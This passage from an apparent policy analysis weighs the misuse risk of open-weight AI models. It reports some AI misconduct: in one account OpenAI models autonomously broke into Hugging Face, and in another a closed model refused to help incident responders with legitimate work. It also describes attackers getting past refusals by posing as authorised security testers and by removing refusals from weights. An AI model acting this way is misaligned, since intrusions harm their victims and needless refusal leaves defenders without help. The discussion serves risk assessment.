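Other results favoured the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

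The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit for the people and models in it, but poor evidence against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which in this sample would mean nine or ten people completing the core tasks instead of five.

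The trial also helps explain why knowledge tests can exaggerate a model's usefulness. Experts write the test questions using the right technical terms, but a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice that an answer is wrong. For the DNA task, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and the AI group requested the correct materials no more often than the other group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it. 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

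The trial could understate the danger for several reasons. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, but somebody determined to cause harm might practise for months. The trial did not include trained biologists, who may be better at getting useful answers and spotting bad ones. Most importantly, the participants used models from mid-2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, four months after the trial ended, so people can now download models that are probably better than those in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

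Other features of the study point the other way. The laboratory was fully equipped, participants did not have to buy materials or avoid attention, and they practised the steps separately instead of combining them into one project. Someone starting from nothing would face more obstacles, which a model might or might not help with.

A trial like this takes months to run and longer to publish, while new models appear every few weeks, so it cannot serve as a routine check before a release. It may be most useful for showing how far the quicker tests can be trusted, which would require repeating it with newer models and more participants.

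### Can a test set an upper limit?

A developer deciding whether to publish weights would like to know the most that anyone could ever do with them. Let *s*(*m*) be the model's score on a dangerous task after somebody applies method *m*, which might be fine-tuning, better tools or simply more attempts. For an attacker with budget *B*, the worst case is

*W*(*B*) = the highest *s*(*m*) among all methods *m* that cost no more than *B*.

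A tester can try only some of those methods. Leaving aside measurement errors and inflated scores, such as those from remembered code, the best test score is at most *W*(*B*), so testing gives a lower limit. Researchers call the shortfall under-elicitation. Nobody can measure it directly, because that would require knowing the method the tester missed.

OpenAI listed several reasons why its own result might be too low. Its training sets were small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The software around the model was basic, and other researchers had obtained better results by letting a model delegate work to copies of itself. OpenAI also did not put back the documents its weapons filter had removed from the pretraining text, and a determined attacker might try to replace them. AISI says its tests probably underestimate open models slightly, because it did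 not tune its setup to them.

A model's benchmark score can understate how capable its pretrained weights could become with further training. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench in July 2026. By August, Z.ai had more than doubled that score, by its own measurements, through further post-training of the same base model. Moonshot's further training of Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro also greatly improved its hacking.

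Both of those improvements came from the original developers, who had experienced staff and large amounts of computing power. Few attackers could match that, and OpenAI's more modest training run for hacking produced almost no improvement. OpenAI had expected targeted improvements, and later attributed the lack of them in hacking to gpt-oss's extensive earlier training as an agent. But GLM-5.2 was also a finished model before Z.ai trained it further. When a malicious fine-tuning test finds little improvement, the score alone does not show whether there was little to find or the tester used too little data or the wrong kind.

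Some attackers could succeed without any training by trying repeatedly. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges at least once. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of a program for flaws in private, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention. Price is not much of a barrier. AISI put the cost of one long run on a cyber range at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the two Claude models it tested.

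The worst case can get worse after release even though the released weights don't change, because new agent software, search tools and training methods can all make the same model more capable. AISI could not tell whether models stalled on its cyber range because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan. If the second reason is common, better software for managing long tasks could raise the scores of models that people downloaded months earlier.

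A tester can only defend a claim about how far a model got with a particular budget, particular methods and the tools available at the time. That claim is more reassuring if the model stays far below the dangerous level despite a great deal of effort than if it ends up just below it. By that standard, OpenAI's hacking result was fairly reassuring in August 2025, since no version of gpt-oss got through even one simulated network without hints. The biology result left a smaller margin, because the altered model performed about as well as o3 and OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High risk in biology.

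## How much harm has come from models without safeguards?

Open image models have done widespread harm, mainly as tools for making sexual images of children. The known harm from text models is much smaller. It includes some mediocre criminal services and a few computer intrusions, and nobody appears to have publicly traced a biological attack to an open-weight model. In the best-documented intrusions, there is no evidence that the attackers had removed a model's refusals. But the known cases are probably an undercount of unknown size, because developers have no record of what people do with models on their own computers.

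### Sexual images

The most regular counts come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity with legal permission to view and assess child sexual abuse material. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) says its analysts judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos from 2025 to show realistic child sexual abuse. They found 3,443 videos, up from 13 the year before. About 65% of them were in the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI.

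Still images have also increased quickly. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the foundation identified 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026 and 4,512 in all of 2025. The headline's 40% compares six months with twelve. The monthly average rose from 376 to 1,052, by a factor of about 2.8.

AI-generated material is still a small part of what the Internet Watch Foundation handles. The foundation confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). Its own *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) puts the number with realistic AI material at 491, up from 193 in 2024. That is about 0.16% of the 2025 total, though the share of images may be different because a single report can cover many images.

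Many of these images harm real people. Offenders train models on photographs of known victims to generate new scenes of abuse. The foundation describes a woman in her twenties, called Olivia in its account, who suffered years of abuse as a small child. Offenders have trained models on the pictures of that abuse and offer them as free downloads.

The Internet Watch Foundation calls open models the tool of choice for offenders who make child sexual abuse material, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making it. These models run offline, and nobody moderates what users request. Some offender forums ban members who try to use cloud services instead, for fear that the company could identify them.

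Besides switching off safeguards, these offenders can give a model a harmful ability it did not have before. They fine-tune image models and share the added weights as a small file, which other people combine with the original model. In December 2025, the foundation's analysts found 202 such files on one forum, some of which reproduced the likeness of a particular child.

Neither source calculates what share of the images came from open models. An image file sometimes records which model produced it, but offenders can delete that information. Closed services have contributed too. People have used popular chatbots to make abuse images despite their guardrails, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR.

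"Nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, have spread the harm to schools. In South Korea in 2024, people made thousands of sexual deepfakes and shared them through networks that covered more than 200 schools and universities. Girls and young women were the main targets, and over 80% of those arrested were teenagers. In Britain, children can ask the Report Remove service to block sexual images of themselves. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* lists 420 reports to the service of images that children believed were fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may come from ordinary photo editing, and the figures do not show which AI models made the others.

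Two things may explain why image models have done so much more visible harm than text models. Image models tend to be smaller, so more people can run and alter them at home. And a sexual image of a real child does harm as soon as somebody makes and shares it, whereas a person who gets instructions for a crime from a text model still has to commit it. Images are also easier to count, since analysts can find them online.

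### How far altered text models have spread

To judge whether text models have done little harm, we need to know how many people could have misused them. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for text models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that somebody had weakened their safeguards. By September 9, 2025, the site had 8,608 such models, from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads.

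That is a large number of downloads but a small part of the site, which then hosted more than 2 million models. One ordinary model, Qwen2.5 7B, had 38.4 million downloads. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which probably brought in some models that nobody had altered to answer dangerous questions. But most of the 20 models chosen for testing had weakened refusals. They complied with an average of 80.0% of 50 unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models.

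Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Someone who runs a model on a rented machine may download it again each time, which inflates the total. But one downloaded copy can serve many people, and Hugging Face does not count copies obtained elsewhere. The total also depends on which models count as altered. The figures in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* imply about 179 million downloads, four times Sokhansanj's total from the same year.

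In May 2026, WYSU reported that Hugging Face had over 6,000 models with refusals removed by direct editing, up from about 600 in 2024. 10a Labs, a security company, found in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* that three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies. One of these accounts has since disappeared from the site, but other people's copies of the same models remain, so taking models down would now achieve little.

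On GitHub, a code-sharing site, 10a Labs also found 1,643 programs that use altered text models. Developers published about 30 new ones a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase started months before the release of software that automatically removes refusals from models. It coincided with better tools for installing models at home, so easier installation seems to have mattered more than the number of altered models available.

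*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found 320,102 services on the public internet that ran language models outside the large AI companies. Most presumably used ordinary models for ordinary purposes. But the study also found widespread security problems, including unauthorised access, so a criminal may be able to use a model on a stranger's machine without downloading one.

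### Crime and fraud

10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 programs, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, including tools for hacking, fraud and writing malware. The figure is rough, because a language model did the classifying and nobody checked its accuracy by hand. The publication of such a program also doesn't mean that anyone has used it to commit a crime. Most of the programs seem to have attracted little interest, since all 1,643 together had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), an average of seven each.

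Criminals have sold access to language models for years. *Malla* (2024) examined these services and identified eight models behind them. Of the four that would produce harmful content without filtering, two were open-weight models and two were older closed models from OpenAI. The closed models were better at writing malicious code and phishing messages, but open models have improved greatly since then, so the comparison is weak evidence of which a criminal would choose today.

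GLM-5.2 attracted criminals' attention soon after its release in June 2026. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, users of Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could talk the model into helping with hacking. An analyst at the security company Halcyon said attackers could now build their own tools instead of buying them from other criminals. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said many of the AI-written exploits and malware that researchers had found in real use were not very good. He thought criminals wanted to use AI on a large scale but mostly lacked the skill.

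One of the clearest cases on record involved an unaltered open model. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, a malicious program that it linked, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. The program used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write commands for collecting files from infected computers. It reached the model through Hugging Face's servers, so the attackers did not need to download or alter it. Google later described the same program under another name.

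Fraud is harder to assess, because there seems to be no estimate of how much money criminals have taken with the help of open models. The amount could be substantial, because a small model on a laptop can write a convincing message and the victim can't tell which model wrote it. WYSU reports that a member of one crime forum asked how to get round a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another recommended software that removes refusals. This shows interest, but not whether anyone made the calls.

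### Intrusions

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described one hacking campaign in July 2026. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking individual connected a DeepSeek model to agent software and directed it through the messaging app Telegram. When early attempts failed, the agent searched for other known software flaws, ranked them and tried some without further help.

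The agent's attempts failed because the targets required a login or had the vulnerable setting switched off. The attacker then exploited other flaws by hand and stole some data, but did not gain full control of any intended target. Unit 42 warned that the attacker was steadily improving the system. The attacker had also set up Qwen, GLM and Kimi models and briefly tried coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. It is unclear whether the DeepSeek model ran on the attacker's own hardware or on a company's servers.

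Another intrusion, in Taiwan in early July, did more damage. The Israeli security company Dream discovered it, and *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) summarises the findings. Over four days, up to eight AI agents at a time mapped 21 government systems. They broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records, then turned to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by describing the attack as an authorised security test.

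Nobody has publicly established that the attack used an open-weight model. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* attributes it to eight open-source AI models, which seems to be a misunderstanding. The agent software was open source, but Dream could not determine which model it used, and eight was the number of agents. The attack also used familiar weaknesses, such as passwords based on employee numbers. An expert quoted by TechRadar said that no previously unknown flaw contributed to it.

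A third report points to open models more directly. In August, the Taiwanese company TeamT5 told Bloomberg that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models to do reconnaissance and write malware. If TeamT5 is right about the cause, this may be the largest known effect of open models on hacking. But the groups might have expanded anyway, and more attacks do not necessarily mean more successful ones. Lee notes that Taiwan's government networks already faced 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day in 2025, up from 2.4 million in 2024.

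Stronger refusals might have slowed these attackers, but the published accounts do not show that any of them had removed refusals from a model. In the Taiwan case, lying to the model was enough to get past its refusals. The cases are therefore evidence about models with weak safeguards more than about models with their safeguards removed.

Closed models have been involved in intrusions that are at least as serious. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, reports that OpenAI's own models, acting autonomously, broke into Hugging Face in July, and that Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate. Anthropic has also described how criminals and a state-backed espionage group used Claude for hacking. Anthropic could investigate those cases because it runs the model and keeps records of its use.

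National or global totals do not measure how much open models have added. By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the 2025 total, according to VulnCheck figures reported by the French site Clubic. VulnCheck, a security firm, attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

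The share of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4%, but the total number of flaws has more than doubled to about 100,000. These figures imply that the number exploited has risen from under 700 to about 1,400. However, defenders are also using AI to find flaws, and the figures do not show whether attackers used open models, closed models or none at all.

### Violence and biology

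The nearest thing to a terrorist case in WYSU's report is a message that the non-profit Counter Extremism Project found in a pro-ISIS chat room. A participant said that an "uncensored" AI had helped with research into explosives for destroying a building. The claim is unverified, concerns explosives rather than biology, and does not identify the model. People have also used popular closed chatbots to plan mass violence, despite their guardrails.

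The apparent absence of a biological attack is only weak evidence of safety. Such attacks were very rare before language models existed, so one would expect few or none over a short period even if models had made them somewhat more likely. If attacks happen at random at an average rate of *λ* per year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is

*P* = e^(−*λT*).

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, about 16 months ago. With *T* = 1.33 years, the chance of seeing no attack stays above 5% until *λ* reaches about 2.25 attacks a year. Sixteen months without a known attack are therefore evidence against frequent attacks, but not against a rate of one a year, which would still be a drastic change from the past. The calculation also assumes that an attack would become public and that investigators would learn which tools the attacker had used. Authorities may keep a failed plot secret, and someone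 who began preparing with a recent model might not be ready yet.

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices gained little measurable help from mid-2025 models. This result is at least as informative as the lack of attacks, although it is less informative about newer models or trained users.

### Why the counts mislead

Before a crime enters the record as a case of open-model misuse, somebody has to notice the crime, recognise that the criminal used AI, and identify the model. If *N* is the true number of cases, the number on record is

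*N*(known) = *N* × *d* × *a* × *m*,

where *d* is the share of crimes that somebody notices, *a* is the share of those in which investigators recognise the use of AI, and *m* is the share of those in which they identify the model. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, and that *d* is 50%, *a* is 10% and *m* is 20%. Only ten cases would appear on record. Now suppose that criminals commit another 1,000 crimes with a closed model, and that its developer catches 30% of them in its own logs. That would put 300 cases on record, so closed models would look thirty times as harmful, although the true numbers are equal. The percentages are invented, but the bias they illustrate is real.

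*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists misuse that nobody can monitor as a problem particular to open-weight models. A developer that also runs its model as a service may see misuse there, but it does not have to publish what it finds. Lee writes that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use of their products. Those companies make many of the most capable open-weight models, so the record of misuse has a large gap.

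Investigators often discover attackers' use of AI only because the attackers were careless. Dream found the Taiwan intrusion through an archive of 1,395 files that was available online. The expert in TechRadar's article said that the agents' activity would have looked like a routine security scan in ordinary logs. Without the archive, Taiwan might have recorded the intrusion as an ordinary break-in or not recorded it at all.

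People with the most to hide have the strongest reason to choose open models. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that logging had deterred attackers from using the best closed models, because a company that discovered them could examine their methods and targets. The offender forums that ban cloud services show the same caution. Saxe predicted in June 2026 that private use of GLM-5.2 would remove this deterrent and lead to many more attacks with AI agents. There is little public evidence of this so far, but such attacks would be hard to detect.

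Public reports of harm also lag behind model releases. On July 30, Unit 42 published its findings about agent activity from as early as May 5. The Taiwan intrusion took over a month to become public. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out later still, so the known cases mostly involve weaker models than the ones people can download now.

Some errors make the harm look larger than it is. The security company ESET announced in August 2025 that it had discovered ransomware that used a local copy of gpt-oss to write its code, but the program was a prototype by researchers at New York University. The count of 411 malicious programs may include jokes and abandoned experiments. The Internet Watch Foundation's totals depend partly on where its analysts look, so a better search can raise the number even if offenders produce no more than before. But the foundation cannot see images on private computers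 or in encrypted chats, and it believes its counts understate the true amount.

Some kinds of harm could stay hidden more easily than others. A biological attack that killed many people would be hard to miss, even if nobody discovered which model had helped. Fraud and espionage can continue for years without anyone learning what tools the perpetrators used, and it would be hard to tell whether models had caused a moderate increase in either.

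The harm from open image models is not small, and it is growing. Text models with their refusals removed have caused little confirmed serious harm, especially given their tens of millions of downloads. They have probably contributed to more fraud and hacking than anyone has documented, but the evidence does not show how much more. There is even less evidence about the most capable open models, which have been available to download for only a few months.

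## Does the small harm weaken or strengthen the case for removal?

The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence either way. No open-weight text model is known to have caused an attack that kills many people or disables services a country depends on, but the most capable models have been public too briefly for this to show much. Whether to remove capabilities depends more on why harm has been low, how much of it removal would prevent, and what else the money could buy. On those grounds, the case for removal is stronger in biology than in computer security. Image models are a separate matter because the harm they do is already large.

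### Why has there been no catastrophe?

Open-weight models may have caused little harm because they were too weak. For hacking, test results support this explanation for most of the period. Ariel Blanco's article *GLM-5.3* describes an Anthropic test of 100 tasks in which a model had to take full control of a program. GLM-5.2 never succeeded, while GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of its attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6%, but Z.ai didn't publish GLM-5.3's weights until August 25, 2026. If weakness explains the low harm, we can't use those years to predict the harm from later models, and developers should adopt removal before their models become capable.

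Attackers may also face obstacles that a model does not remove. Few people want to carry out a biological attack, and those who try need materials, a laboratory and patience. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents is zero. Hackers also need more than a software flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 build a web page that steals a file from anyone who opens it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert notes. If obstacles like these explain the low harm, removal adds little for now, because attackers lacked something other than the model's knowledge. That could change once AI agents can do more of the remaining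 steps.

The harm may instead have been small because defenders adapted in time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in important software while attackers had nothing comparable. If this is the explanation, money spent on defence has worked, and removal might do harm by taking useful models away from defenders. But defenders would have to keep succeeding with every new model.

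Finally, some of the harm may have gone unseen. In October 2026 the security company SOCRadar described a server that criminals linked to two ransomware groups had left open to the internet. According to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026), the criminals had targeted an estimated 62 organisations. AI agents carried out the intrusions, with a person approving each step, and the server held 8,257 messages from 133 sessions. If the criminals had secured the server, investigators might never have learned that AI was involved. If many cases stay hidden, a developer who relies on the public record will spend too little on removal. However, hidden cases can better explain why little fraud or extortion is known than why there has been no known catastrophe, because people would notice a catastrophe.

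These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What should happen as open models improve | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Models were too weak | Serious harm rises within months of a more capable release | Compare incidents before and after the release |
| Attackers face other obstacles | Harm stays level while test scores rise | Run trials with novices and trained users, and study failed plots |
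| Defences adapted | Harm rises mainly where people update software late or never | Compare well-kept and neglected systems |
| Harm went unseen | Known cases stay few, but close investigations keep finding more | Examine a random sample of crimes for signs of AI |

More than one explanation can be true, and the mix probably differs between hacking and biology. There is some evidence on hacking from autumn 2026. *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) describes a wave of incidents and newly disclosed flaws that security experts called "Black October". Two of the flaws were about ten years old and affected PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, at first knew of no attacks that used them, but five days later it listed them as actively exploited. In November, Google reported that state-backed hackers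 and criminals were adopting systems of several cooperating AI agents (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*).

If earlier models were too weak, one would expect attacks to rise as models improve. But the rise is not evidence about open-weight models in particular. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that researchers found the PHP flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model. The ransomware criminals used commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many companies, rather than running a model on their own machines.

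That last detail is relevant to Saxe's prediction that criminals would use GLM-5.2 privately. Running it takes eight high-end processors, and he expected some criminals to sell access to others, as they already sell malware. If investigators find such a market, it will suggest that the lack of a good private model had been holding criminals back. If they look for a year or two and find none, other obstacles probably matter more.

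### What a quiet year proves if the models were weak

Suppose an optimist thinks that capable open models would lead to a catastrophe with a probability of 1% per year, and a pessimist puts it at 40%. A year passes without one. Bayes' rule gives the effect on somebody who was undecided between them:

odds on the pessimist afterwards = odds before × *P*(quiet | pessimist right) / *P*(quiet | optimist right).

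*P*(quiet | pessimist right) is the probability of a year without a catastrophe if the pessimist is right, and the other term is the same probability if the optimist is right. If that year's models lacked the ability to help, both expected a quiet year, so both probabilities are practically 1, the fraction is 1, and the odds don't change.

In reality nobody is sure how capable the models were. Let *w* be the probability that they were too weak. Then

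*P*(quiet | pessimist right) = *w* + (1 − *w*) × 0.60

*P*(quiet | optimist right) = *w* + (1 − *w*) × 0.99.

The table shows the results for somebody who started at 50%.

| Probability that the models were too weak | Quiet year if pessimist right | Quiet year if optimist right | Belief in the pessimist afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.960 | 0.999 | 49% |
| 50% | 0.800 | 0.995 | 45% |
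| 0% | 0.600 | 0.990 | 38% |

If the models were probably too weak, the quiet year should hardly change anyone's mind. Even if they were certainly capable, it should move an undecided person only from 50% to 38%.

This argument works only for pessimists who said beforehand that the danger would come later. Anyone who predicted a catastrophe from the open models of 2023 was wrong. A pessimist who explains every year of little harm by saying the models were still too weak is making a claim that no evidence could count against. To prevent this, both sides would have to agree in advance on what test result would show that a model is no longer too weak. For hacking, GLM-5.3's results are a reasonable candidate, since they came close to those of Mythos Preview, the model that prompted many of the warnings. Biology has no agreed threshold, and knowledge tests are a poor guide to what a novice could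 do with a model's help.

### How long would the quiet have to last?

A second calculation shows how much reassurance a record without catastrophes can give. Count one model-year for every year that one model is available for download. If the probability of a catastrophe is *p* in each model-year, and the model-years are independent, the probability of seeing none in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of such a record solves

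(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ten models that have each been public for three years make 30 model-years. With no catastrophe in that time, one can say with 95% confidence that the yearly probability is below about 3/30, or 10%. (The exact figure is 9.5%.)

The rule only works if the models are comparable, and thirty model-years of Llama 2 and its contemporaries are no evidence about GLM-5.3. By December 5, 2026, GLM-5.3 had been public for 102 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro for about 30, for a total of 0.36 model-years. Over so short a period, the rule only limits the expected number of catastrophes to 3/0.36, or about eight, per year. Nobody predicted that many, so the record of the most capable open models rules out almost no predictions about hacking.

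Steady improvement in models also weakens the rule. Suppose three years pass without a catastrophe. If the rate was constant, the rule limits it to 3/3, or one a year. But if better models doubled the rate each year, the rates were *λ*, 2*λ* and 4*λ*. The rule then limits their sum, 7*λ*, to 3, so the rate in the fourth year, 8*λ*, could be as high as 8 × 3/7, or about 3.4, which is more than three times the limit for a constant rate.

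Model-years are not really independent either, so the true *n* is smaller than the number of model-years. An attacker who can choose among ten similar models will mostly use one of them, so ten models in one year may provide little more evidence than one.

How low would the probability have to be before removal stopped being worth its price? If *C* is what removal costs, *r* the share of catastrophes it would prevent and *H* the damage one would do, removal pays for itself when

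*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*.

If *C* is $10 million, *r* is 10% and *H* is $10 billion (all invented figures), removal is worthwhile when *p* is above 1% a year. By the rule of three, showing that *p* is below 1% requires 300 comparable model-years without a catastrophe, such as ten models over thirty years. Models change far too fast for that many model-years to be comparable, so even a decade without a catastrophe could not show that *p* is below 1%.

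Sceptics can fairly answer that, with a large enough *H*, this reasoning would justify almost any precaution against almost any imagined disaster. Supporters of removal therefore need to show from tests and trials that *p* and *r* are not tiny. For hacking, they have good evidence about what models can do but little evidence that removal prevents much. For biology, filtering has kept knowledge out of small models, but it is uncertain how much a model helps attackers.

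### The argument from GLM-5.3

Lambert made the argument from low harm most directly. On October 6, 2026, six weeks after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, he wrote on his site Interconnects that warnings about such models had been exaggerated. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) quotes the core of that argument and reconsiders it after the events of late October.

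Lambert's argument starts from the reaction to Mythos Preview in April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model, and Anthropic wrote that the consequences of such abilities spreading could be severe. GLM-5.3 then reached about the same level, and anyone could download it. A month later, little seemed to have changed in public, so Lambert concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought existing trends would speed up rather than jump suddenly.

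He was arguing against alarm about open models, not against filtering them. But if he is right, removing hacking skill would prevent less harm than its supporters think. According to *GLM-5.3*, he also observed that most publicly recorded AI-assisted attacks involved closed models.

Six weeks without a reported major attack give Lambert good evidence against predictions of immediate chaos, but almost none against a slower, serious increase. If GLM-5.3 caused one major attack a week on average, the probability of none in the first six weeks would be only 0.25%. If it caused one every three months, the probability would be e^(−0.46), or 63%, even if every attack became public at once. Such reports often take a month or more.

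The inference from August back to April is weaker. Defenders spent the months in between fixing flaws with the help of Mythos Preview. If that work is why GLM-5.3 did little visible damage, a leak in April could have been much worse. Lambert's evidence doesn't show whether the danger was always small or defenders had time to reduce it.

On October 30 he wrote that he largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it. He granted that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period when companies must make expensive changes to how they maintain software. He had also admitted that he is not a security expert and that a proper answer will take years. In Interconnects' earlier *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he had accepted that hacking was a more tangible danger than the biological risks people associated with GPT-4. He disagrees with the pessimists about how large the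 danger is and how suddenly it would arrive.

### Added risk and the burden of proof

Other sceptics begin with how much risk a release adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a six-step framework for assessing this marginal risk. An analyst identifies the threat, estimates the risk without open models, lists existing defences, looks for evidence of the risk open models add, assesses how easily people could defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When they applied the framework to published work on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little research to say how much risk open models added. Studies often disagreed because they had covered different steps.

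In the ransomware case, The Hacker News reports that when a hosted model refused a request, the criminals rewrote it as part of an authorised security test. People who can get what they want from a commercial service this way would lose little if an open-weight model lacked the same skill, and removing it would have had some downside for the developer.

According to The Next Web, researchers at the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that reliably defeated the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developers can repair such weaknesses because they host the models. The baseline therefore depends on how well closed developers stop criminals. If they improve, an open model with the same abilities adds more risk, even though the model has not changed. The baseline also rises with each open release, which is why OpenAI advised developers to consider absolute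 risk as well.

The US government adopted a version of the marginal-risk approach in July 2024. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

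Opponents of regulation can cite the first half of that finding, but it is a weaker argument against removal. The NTIA considered whether the government should restrict publication. A developer that filters its own training text restricts nobody else, so it can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a government would need for a ban. The advice to watch and then act also has a gap, because a model that has already been released cannot be withdrawn, even if acting late stops the next release.

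Some broader arguments for open models do not count against removal. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026), considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest reason to have open models. A model without detailed knowledge of pathogens serves that purpose nearly as well as one with it. Businesses could still own their copy, run it privately and adapt it to their work.

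### What defenders lose

The harm to defenders is a more serious objection, and its best-known example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent carried out the entire intrusion, getting into some internal datasets and obtaining several credentials. The company found no sign that the agent had altered the public models on the site.

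The attack left records of tens of thousands of automated actions, far more than people could read quickly. Hugging Face's staff gave the records to a leading American model, which refused to help. According to Fortune (2026), the company said that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff instead used GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines without sending stolen credentials and other sensitive data to another company.

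Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that the episode reverses the usual story. A closed company's agent carried out the attack, the closed model would not help the victim, and an open model did. Ng accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts, but thinks that whether a tool does harm depends mostly on how people use it. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues more generally that attackers will find capable tools anyway, and that open models give ordinary defenders comparable ones.

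This was a failure of refusals, and removal would avoid that particular failure, because a model without hacking skill has no need for refusals that depend on guessing who is asking. But removal could also leave defenders worse off. Hugging Face's engineers could have stripped the refusals from an open model in an afternoon, just as an attacker could, but they could not have restored missing knowledge during an emergency.

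Supporters of removal can reply that reading the traces of an attack takes less dangerous skill than building an exploit. A developer might remove the ability to build exploits and keep most of the ability to read traces, which is roughly what Moonshot attempted with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nobody has published a test of how well that model investigates intrusions compared with a version that kept the security training. Defenders also have another route to closed models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic let registered organisations use their most capable models for security work, but a small company may not have registered before it discovers a break-in.

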